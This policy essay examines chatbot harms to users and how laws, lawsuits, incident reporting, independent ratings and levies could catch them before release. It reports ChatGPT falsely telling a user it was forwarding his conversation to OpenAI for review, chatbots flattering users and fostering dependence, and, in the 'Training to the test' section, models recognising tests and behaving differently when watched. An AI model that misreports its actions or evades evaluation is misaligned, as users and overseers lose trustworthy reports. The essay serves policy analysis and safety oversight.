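Tests are much worse at detecting harmful changes in the user. A simulated teenager can't become lonely, stop seeing friends or lose touch with reality. Researchers can score whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but to learn whether users become dependent, they need to study real people, usually for more than a few days.

A staged release can find some of these harms while they are still small. Suppose a new memory feature causes a serious delusion in one user in 10,000 within a month. A company should expect about five cases if it releases the feature to 50,000 people, compared with 1,000 if it releases it to 10 million at once. The harm to those five people is a good reason to begin with adult volunteers who know they are testing the feature. But a trial on adults may miss a danger specific to teenagers, so teenagers would need a separate, cautious stage.

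Somebody also has to notice the five cases of delusion. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built an automated monitor for manipulative or isolating replies and tested it on five models' answers to 100 prompts. It caught 59% of such replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. At that detection rate, a monitor would be expected to catch three of the five cases, with about a 1% chance of missing them all.

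False alarms are the bigger problem. Bad replies made up 13% of that test, and 63% of the monitor's warnings were correct. If 0.15% of replies were bad, the same monitor would catch 89 bad replies in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 5,100 good ones. Ordinary conversations are easier to judge than test prompts, so the share of false alarms might be lower in practice, but people would still have to review many harmless private messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group doing this work at OpenAI can't keep up.

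A flag also protects no one unless someone acts on it. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the Brooks transcript, but this doesn't show whether anyone at the company saw a warning at the time. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

Emotional dependence is the hardest harm to detect before release, because it can develop without any single message looking alarming. A company could test for it by giving a feature to a random half of its volunteers and comparing the two halves' sleep, friendships and loneliness after six months. That is slow for an industry that updates its products every few weeks, but the company could keep the feature out of teenagers' accounts while it waits for the results.

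## What lawsuits and the new state laws require

When OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025, no law required it to test for flattery first. Courts and state legislatures have since begun to limit what chatbot companies may release. They were mostly responding to deaths, but a lawsuit or law prompted by one death can still make companies act earlier next time.

### The *Garcia* ruling

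The most important court decision on chatbots so far came on 21 May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google over her son's death. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, but she let most of it go forward. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

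Character.AI argued that its app was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. Conway noted that courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. She therefore allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

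This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design produces its words. If a character tells a 14-year-old that it loves him, the sentence is expression, but letting characters talk that way to minors is a design choice. Another judge could classify the same conversation differently.

The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit. Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they are. If a higher court decides that they are, it will be harder for families to sue over a chatbot's replies and for states to defend laws that forbid particular ones.

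Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that the technology began at Google and that Character.AI could not have run without Google's computing power. This matters when a small developer cannot pay a large judgment. If suppliers can also be liable, a company like OpenAI has a reason to check what a toy maker does with its model before a child is hurt.

One part of the ruling could discourage companies from studying harm. To show that Google knew of the danger, Garcia relied partly on research by Google's own employees into the risks of its models. Because families can use such research as evidence against a company, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to do less of it. A law that requires the research removes that option.

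Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, called the decision "truly historic". The law professor Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, where he thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or lawyers might instead overrun the AI industry. The case settled, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. Other courts do not have to follow it.

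### How a ruling can change a design

Even a preliminary ruling can affect products that nobody has sued over, because it changes what a company expects to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects its companion app to contribute to two suicides a year. A quarter of the families sue, and each successful suit costs $20 million. If a family that sues has a 5% chance of success, the developer's expected cost is:

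*2 × 25% × 5% × $20 million = $500,000 a year*

If a ruling raises that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $2 million. Suppose a better crisis safeguard would halve the deaths and cost $800,000 a year. Before the ruling, it would have saved the developer $250,000 in expected damages, which is less than it costs. After the ruling, it would save $1 million, so the developer has a financial reason to build it before launch.

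A real developer doesn't know these numbers. It can learn little from settlements whose terms are private, and it had no jury award for a chatbot death to use as a guide when *Garcia* settled. As Shavell's model implies, the incentive is also much weaker for harms that few people sue over, such as emotional dependence.

### Meta's $18 billion settlement

Lawsuits over social media have gone further than those over chatbots. New Mexico tried its own case against Meta and won $375 million in civil penalties. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million after ruling that the company had created a public nuisance, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with most of the other states.

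Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The states had accused Meta of using features that encouraged children to use Facebook and Instagram excessively and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the accusations and admitted no wrongdoing.

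The settlement also sets rules for Meta's future conduct. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, and the California Attorney General says that only a parent can lift the overnight block. Meta must also strengthen its age checks. According to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026), an independent auditor will monitor compliance for ten years. Meta pays the auditor, but Meta and the states choose it together, so the company has less control than it would over a consultant it hired alone. The judge signed the agreement as a court judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land, so the states can go back to court if Meta breaks it.

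These duties may matter more than the money. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that only $12.19 billion of the main agreement is certain, spread over ten years. That averages about $1.2 billion a year, compared with Meta's revenue of about $200 billion in 2025.

Meta owes the other $4.9 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. It still urged TikTok and YouTube to accept them, arguing that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious commercial reason to want its rivals bound by the same limits, but its argument is a good one, because the judgment binds only Meta and a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can open a companion app. A state that wanted the same terms from every chatbot company would have to sue each one or pass a law.

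### California's first chatbot law

California passed such a law, SB 243, in October 2025. It defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies market them, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The text of the law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), forbids companies to offer these chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish details of the protocol. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human.

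From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress. The count also leaves out users the chatbot should have referred but didn't.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That minimum helps people whose losses are small or hard to prove.

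In the same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it would effectively ban children from using chatbots. A California Legislature analysis quotes his promise to work on a bill the following year that would build on SB 243, and the new bill became SB 1119.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. From then on, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must carry out a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version.

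Under the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026), the assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must summarize its test results, describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it used. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks and keep a record of them.

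The law also sets a number of safeguards directly:

- The company must publish a child-safety policy that describes how it prevents harm.
- A crisis protocol must refer children to help. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
- Push notifications are off by default, a session can last at most an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
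- Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with an exception for users aged 16 and 17 if the company has effective controls.
- The company must take reasonable measures to stop 14 kinds of behaviour, including romantic talk, excessive flattery, claims to have feelings, and discouraging a child from taking a break.

These rules apply unless the company determines that a user is an adult. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, that phones and app stores will send each app a signal of the user's age bracket. For chatbots on the web, where that signal may be missing, draft state regulations would allow methods such as facial age estimation but would not accept a user's own statement of their age. A company can also skip age checks and apply the child protections to everyone. That would avoid the privacy objections to age checks but would limit adults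 to two hours a day.

If the law had been in force in April 2025, it would probably have applied to that month's ChatGPT update. The update changed how the chatbot behaved for hundreds of millions of people, and the law lists excessive flattery among the behaviours that companies must try to prevent. OpenAI would have needed to consider flattery before release, but it would also have decided for itself whether the update was a "substantial modification".

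Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, without having to show that any child was hurt. If an app with 10,000 young users negligently left push notifications on, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. This gives companies a reason to prevent the slow harms that rarely lead to private lawsuits, if prosecutors find out about the violation.

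Families can sue too, but only if a child suffers actual harm because the company broke the rules on crisis responses, default settings, notices or forbidden behaviour. They cannot sue under this law over a skipped risk assessment. The enacted version omits two provisions of an earlier draft: a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, much like the duty of care that Nonnecke wants from Congress, and punitive damages.

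### New York and Colorado

New York instead restricts specific features, under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature and forbids companies to provide them unless they have established that the user is not a minor. It does not require a risk assessment or an audit. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

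The forbidden features include replies that suggest the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user, offer the chatbot's "personal opinions", or flatter the user. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the list, so the state can respond to new designs without passing another law.

Outsiders can check whether a company obeys a ban on specific behaviour more easily than they can judge the quality of its risk assessment, since anyone can open an account and see what the chatbot does. But several of the twelve categories are very broad. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a maths tutor that says "great work" might be encouraging a student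 or flattering one.

New York's rule on memory could make a crisis more dangerous. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she is thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday she asks how many of her pills are safe to take. Read literally, the law stops the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to recognize the danger. California's limits on memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed to keep a child safe.

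The two states also treat occasional failures differently. California requires reasonable measures to prevent bad replies, so one bad reply does not by itself break the law. New York's definitions cover a feature that produces a forbidden reply "at any point" in an interaction, and no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce one. The statute doesn't specify whether each reply is a separate violation. If it is, penalties for 1,000 flattering replies could be up to $25 million.

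Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, is milder. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes rules for AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. From January 2027, companies must estimate users' ages and may not reward minors with points for using a chatbot more. They must also take technically feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. They must have a crisis protocol for users of any age. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) adds that, from July 2027, companies must file annual reports, which the state will publish.

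| Law | Main duties start | Risk assessment before release | Outside check | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | No | Published annual reports from companies | AI notice and crisis protocol |
| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Yes | Independent audit, first due by January 2029 for large companies | Only if the company treats all users as children |
| New York | January 2027 | No | Attorney general can investigate complaints and sue | Only if the company has not established their age |
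| Colorado | January 2027 | No | Published annual reports from companies | AI notice and crisis protocol |

### Old harms and future products

All of these laws responded to harm. Adam Raine's mother testified for the California bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), and a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis cited several incidents of self-harm and suicide. At the New York signing, Hochul described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died. Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* links Colorado's law to concern about several young people's suicides.

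But the laws also cover chatbots that nobody has used yet. If a company invents a new kind of companion in 2028, California will require the company to look for foreseeable harms to children before launch. The infant-sleep rule worked the same way. The change came fairly late for chatbots, as Adam's Law starts to apply in July 2027, more than two years after Raine's death.

The best-known cases involved teenagers and suicide, so legislators covered those subjects most thoroughly. Allan Brooks was an adult whose delusions grew over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Neither Adam's Law nor New York's law would have done much for him if OpenAI had confirmed his age. A crisis protocol might not have helped either, because a man who believes he is saving the world may never mention suicide.

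Under Adam's Law, a company can also avoid most of its duties by barring children, but it must then check users' ages and publish how it does so. That may be sensible for a companion app built for adults, but it leaves lonely or mentally ill adults with little protection beyond SB 243's crisis referral.

### Self-assessment and vague standards

Adam's Law falls short of premarket review because no official has to approve the assessment. The company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides which measures are reasonable. If a chatbot mishandled 5% of simulated crises, the law would require the company to reduce the risk, but it sets no maximum failure rate for release.

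Much therefore depends on how courts interpret words such as "reasonable" and "severe" in each case. Congress used similarly vague wording in 1838, when it required steamboat owners to employ "a competent number of experienced and skilful engineers". California's law is much more specific about time limits and notifications than about psychological harm, so companies will probably comply most reliably with the parts that are easiest to measure.

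The audit only partly fills the gap. An outside auditor must check whether the company has followed the law and review the tests behind its safeguards. But the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029, 18 months after the assessments begin. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a longer summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause".

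Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. That probably exempts most companion apps, including some that did worst in the Singapore crisis test. These companies must still carry out the assessment and add the safeguards, but it is less likely that anyone will check whether they have. California could have required a cheaper audit of the crisis protocol alone, since small developers can less easily afford an auditor.

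Private lawsuits can help enforce these vague standards. Adam's Law states that its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it does not protect a company from a product-liability suit. A family that sues may obtain the company's risk assessment and use it to show that the company knew of a danger and released the chatbot anyway. That should encourage companies to fix the problems they find, though it may also lead them to write assessments that identify few problems.

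### Congress

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by 28 October 2026, despite the House package in June and the Senate committee votes in August. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, described Congress that day as doing little to regulate AI. A bill that clears a Senate committee still needs a vote of the full Senate, and both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president.

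The bills propose different remedies. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from companion chatbots, while the CHATBOT Act would give parents more control over their children's use. The bill from Representatives Foushee and Casar would require safety assessments, which is closer to California's approach.

A federal law could also weaken protection if it replaced stricter state laws with a lower standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump has continued to warn states against regulating AI, although he specified in his December 2025 executive order that his proposal for overriding state laws should exempt child-safety rules. A company planning a chatbot for 2028 therefore can't be sure which rules will apply, so it has a reason to put off expensive changes.

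### Other countries

The European Union uses both advance rules and liability. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator can therefore act before harm occurs if it can show that such harm is reasonably likely. Most chatbots need no outside approval before release.

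Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which settles the question that Conway had to work around. It also allows compensation for medically recognized psychological harm, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, a court may presume that a defect caused the harm if the injured person would otherwise find it too difficult to prove.

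Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess risks to children, and to reassess them before any significant change. It was written mainly for social media and search engines, so it did not cover some chatbots that only talk to one person at a time. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content, but much of what harms chatbot users, such as flattery or emotional dependence, is legal.

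In Australia, industry bodies drafted codes that the online-safety regulator, eSafety, then made enforceable. Since March 2026, the codes have required providers of companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for violations. This arrangement uses companies' knowledge of their own products, as supporters of industry leadership recommend, but companies must follow the resulting codes.

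China comes closest to premarket review. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and official filings for public AI services that can influence public opinion, although the authorities' main concern has been political content. In December 2025 its internet regulator published a first draft of rules for human-like chatbots. Under the draft, a person would have to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. A service would also need a new security assessment once it reached one million registered users, but it could harm many people before then.

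## Reporting, investigation, independent testing and levies

California's Adam's Law requires companies to look for dangers before launch, but the companies do most of this work on their own products. Other industries involve outsiders sooner. Manufacturers must report hazards, investigators publish the causes of crashes, laboratories rate cars, and British gambling companies pay for research they don't control. Chatbots so far have only weak versions of these arrangements.

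### The duty to report a hazard

American companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products must tell the CPSC about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury within 24 hours of obtaining the information. The duty applies even if the product has hurt nobody. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The agency advises companies to report "when in doubt", and many reports lead to no corrective action.

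The CPSC usually keeps these reports confidential unless it sues, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or gets the manufacturer's consent. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for the manufacturer, but parents can't look up what it has admitted.

Some companies have waited years to report defects. Between 2013 and 2022, the bicycle-parts maker Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about cranksets that came apart while people were riding, and it changed the design or manufacturing nine times (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026, *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*). In March 2026 it agreed to pay $11.5 million for failing to report the defect immediately. Similarly, the shopping channel HSN received reports of injuries from clothing steamers between 2012 and 2019, but the recall came only in 2021, and HSN paid $16 million (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC's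 2024 Year in Review*). These cases don't show how common late reporting is, because a company that reports on time rarely makes the news.

A large company might also find the penalties bearable. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* gives the maximum for a related series of violations as $17.15 million, after a 2021 adjustment. Enforcement also requires a working regulator, and by August 2025 resignations and dismissals had left the CPSC with one commissioner, Peter Feldman. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements* (2026) notes that no court had yet decided whether the commission could lawfully delegate almost all its authority to him.

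This duty probably covers a talking teddy bear but not a companion app, because the law defines a consumer product as an "article". If FoloToy had learned that its bear was telling children where to find knives, it would have had a strong reason to report it to the CPSC within a day, while the maker of an app that did the same would have had no such duty.

### Aviation's near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

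The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked NASA to run the system because NASA could not punish pilots. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the details that identify the reporter and destroy the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

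Pilots who report get limited protection. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot reported it within ten days.

The system sends alerts to people who can fix the reported problems, since it can't fix them itself. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It also contributed to the 1981 rule that bars cockpit crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The reports also can't be used to calculate a reliable accident rate, because people choose whether to send them.

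A confidential reporting system like this could have helped chatbot companies learn from one another. On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company disclosed that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. An engineer who had noticed the problem earlier could have used such a system to warn Character.AI and Replika before OpenAI disclosed it.

Legal protection for companies that report incidents would need limits. A state could waive its own fines for a company that promptly reported a near miss, such as a chatbot endorsing the suicide plan of a user who survived unharmed. Families should still be able to sue over injuries, because otherwise a company could avoid the consequences of a death by reporting it. The FAA's waiver similarly doesn't cover accidents.

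### What chatbot companies must report

JCOTS found that many of the new state laws require annual reports on safety measures and incidents. These reports are useful for spotting trends but come far too late to warn other companies about a fault. For the largest models, European law is closer to the CPSC's approach. Virginia considered a deadline for chatbot companies but did not adopt it.

| Law or bill | What companies report | Deadline | Who receives it |
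|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-product law | Defects that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours | CPSC, mostly in confidence |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and crisis protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Annual safety report | Yearly from July 2027 | The state, which publishes it |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths | "Without undue delay" | European Commission's AI Office |
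| Virginia SB 796, not passed | Known deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot | 15 days | State attorney general |

The Virginia bill would have allowed penalties of up to $50,000 for each day of a violation. A company that reported a death 343 days late could have owed as much as the CPSC's maximum penalty. But the bill covered only companies with at least 500,000 monthly users, which would have exempted many companion apps.

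It also applied only to incidents the company knew about, and a company often sees only an inactive account when a user dies. Reporting every user's death wouldn't help either. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and about half of adults use chatbots. If people who die by suicide use them at the same rate, more than 24,000 of those deaths involve a chatbot user, and most probably have no connection to the chatbot.

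Clinicians could fill part of this gap. JCOTS suggests that Virginia's local mental-health agencies collect data on crises associated with digital products. A nurse who asks about chatbots when admitting a psychotic patient may learn something the company would never find out. Users also describe problems in app-store reviews. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 reviews of five companion apps and used software to find those that matched behaviours they had seen in their own tests. A regulator could do this cheaply, though angry customers are not a representative sample and the people worst affected may not write reviews.

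Federal legislators have shown more interest in other dangers. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would do little for a user who had become dependent on an ordinary companion app.

### Investigating causes without assigning liability

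According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the US National Transportation Safety Board is an independent agency that determines the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country, and of major accidents in other kinds of transport, and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. The board does not decide who should pay, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although the facts its investigators gather can be used in court.

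This separation lets the board ask a broader question than a court does. Garcia's suit ended in a settlement, so no court published findings about what happened between her son and the chatbot. A safety board would have continued investigating after the settlement.

The board can respond quickly to an accident, but it can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the board issued urgent recommendations, and the FAA restricted helicopters on the route. The board's final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The NTSB complained that Congress left for its August 2026 recess without acting on a final bill.

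*Beyond Training* (2026) considers copying this model for AI. It describes an argument by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the European Union should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. According to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both American parties proposed such a board in November 2026. The proposal followed a series of technology outages, so the board might never examine a teenager's death.

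The nearest predecessor to a chatbot investigation board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 and modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. In 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board had no power to demand evidence, and the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another hacking campaign. A chatbot board that depended on one department's support could disappear the same way.

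### What investigators would need to see

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports identify the exact model and system version, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the chatbot's replies are. It also recommends that companies log changes, so that investigators can tell whether a recent update introduced the problem. In a severe case, investigators might need to run the same version of the model, perhaps at the company's offices, which they couldn't do if the company had deleted it.

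*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains how an investigator's access to an AI system limits what they can conclude. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds records of what the system did, and white-box access adds the model's inner workings and training data. In the Allan Brooks case, outsiders have the transcript, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether anyone there saw a warning at the time.

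Such access raises serious privacy problems. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes, and about friends who never agreed to appear in a company's records. American law generally bars companies that store people's communications from giving the contents to the government without a warrant. It is unclear how far this covers chatbot conversations, and a safety board normally uses subpoenas, not criminal warrants. Consent from a living user would avoid much of the difficulty, and a dead user's family may already have the transcript, as the Raines did.

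The board would also need records of similar conversations to learn whether one failure was part of a pattern. Removing names helps protect privacy, but someone who describes her job, her town and her divorce may still be easy to identify. A federal court accepted some of this risk in a copyright case when it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

A chatbot investigation board could handle sensitive conversations the way the NTSB handles cockpit voice recordings. NTSB investigators listen to the whole recording, but the law forbids the board to release the audio, and it publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. A chatbot board would need to act quickly, though, because OpenAI normally erases a conversation within about 30 days after a user deletes it.

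Even with full access, investigators would struggle to say what caused a suicide. They could establish that a chatbot discouraged a boy from talking to his mother, but not what he would have done otherwise. They would also have to be selective about what they read, since Brooks's million-word conversation alone would take about 67 hours at 250 words a minute.

### Crash ratings and the cars that followed

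NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for new cars in 1979. Manufacturers could still sell a car that scored badly if it met the compulsory standards. In a 1994 evaluation for the agency, Charles Kahane examined head-on collisions between a car with a good test score and a car with a poor one. The driver of the car with the good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die. Test scores improved between the 1979 and 1991 models, and belted drivers' risk of dying in head-on collisions fell by about the same percentage.

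Carmakers were improving their designs for other reasons too, so the ratings didn't cause the whole decline. But some manufacturers clearly responded to them. In 1997 a new European program gave the Rover 100 one star out of five for protecting adults. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car within a year. Volvo earned four stars a few months after the Rover's rating, although the industry had said that was impossible.

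By the mid-2000s nearly every car in the American tests earned four or five stars for frontal crashes. That was good for drivers, but buyers could no longer use the ratings to choose between cars, so NHTSA introduced harder tests for 2011 models.

### Ratings for chatbots

Common Sense Media (2026) modelled its Youth AI Safety Institute on crash testing. The institute opened in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). It currently rates Claude "moderate risk" and rates both Grok and the AI features in Google Search "unacceptable risk". It also rated ChatGPT for Teens "unacceptable".

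These ratings inform parents, but they don't yet give most companies a reachable target. In August 2026, JCOTS noted that Common Sense Media rated the chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI either "high" or "unacceptable" risk. Carmakers, by contrast, could see a competitor earn more stars and sell more cars. If almost every chatbot fails, the ratings give parents little help choosing among them, and a company may conclude that it won't lose customers over a bad rating.

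People also agree more readily about what a car should do in a crash than about what a chatbot should do for a teenager. The institute criticized ChatGPT because students could leave its tutoring mode during hours their parents had set for study. OpenAI told Fried that it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. No test can settle that disagreement, though a clearer label might keep parents from assuming that students can't leave the mode.

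A chatbot that meets the required standard can still fail a test by chance. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects a chatbot to respond properly at least 95% of the time on five severe harms, and it reported that ChatGPT for Teens fell short on three. If a test for one harm used 100 independent prompts, a chatbot whose true success rate was exactly 95% would score below 95% about 38% of the time. Publishing the score with its margin of error would be fairer than publishing only a pass or fail.

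The institute takes money from Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says it has complete editorial independence and excludes funders' current employees from its advisory board. Its rating of ChatGPT is some evidence that donors can't buy a good score. Claude's better rating is open to suspicion because Anthropic is a donor, but Claude also did best in the Singapore crisis test, which had different funders and used a different method.

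### Training to the test

The institute plans to publish tests that developers can run on their own models. Companies could then find problems before launch, but they could also tune a chatbot to the exact test prompts. Carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the side of the car that insurers tested. Volkswagen went further and equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

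A chatbot can behave differently in tests even if no engineer designed it to cheat. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes generated comments that it seemed to be in a test. A model that detects that a teenage user is simulated may respond more cautiously than it would to a real teenager.

Testers can make it harder for companies to train chatbots to the test by publishing some prompts and keeping others secret. If a chatbot suggests a crisis line in 98% of the public conversations but only 80% of equally difficult secret ones, the company has probably trained it to the test. Testers should also replace the secret prompts regularly and use ordinary accounts that the company can't identify. Some tuning is harmless or even good, since a chatbot trained on many different crisis conversations may also handle new ones better.

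The institute's larger limitation is that it mostly tests products after the public can use them. Some proposals would give outsiders earlier access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). The arrangement would be voluntary, so a company could end it. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five organizations to check whether models meet standards for reducing risk. If companies choose and pay their own verifier, they may prefer a lenient one, as Federal Pacific might have for its circuit breakers.

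### Britain's compulsory gambling levy

For years Britain required gambling companies to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but did not set an amount, and some gave only token sums. In 2019 five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions tenfold, to 1% of what they kept from gamblers after paying winnings, but the promise did not bind their competitors.

In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking donations from the gambling industry for its clinics, partly because patients were uneasy about where the money came from.

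A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from gamblers, with most online companies paying the highest rate. An online casino that keeps £100 million owes £1.1 million. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with half for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Public bodies distribute the money, so the companies don't choose the research questions.

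It is too early to know whether the levy has reduced gambling harm. The switch from donations to a levy also disrupted existing services. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the donations, arranged to close by March 2026, and some groups it had funded worried about a gap before the new money arrived. Awkwardly, such a levy also raises more when gamblers lose more.

### A share of AI research budgets

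Matias and Epps want AI companies to give 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science. They also suggest enrolling hospital patients in long-term studies and having clinics ask new patients about AI use. These studies could measure how often chatbots contribute to a crisis.

But they ask companies to commit the money and do not specify a law that would compel them to. The proposal is modeled on the Human Genome Project, which was easier to arrange because public agencies set aside part of their own budgets. OpenAI would give up money it could spend on building a better chatbot, while its competitors might keep theirs. Only a compulsory version would avoid the problem that weakened Britain's donations.

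Research spending may also be the wrong basis for a levy, because many companion app makers rent a model from a larger company and do little research. The invented companies below show how much the choice of basis matters.

| | Large AI company | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 billion | $20 million |
| Research budget | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| Levy at 4% of research | $400 million | $20,000 |
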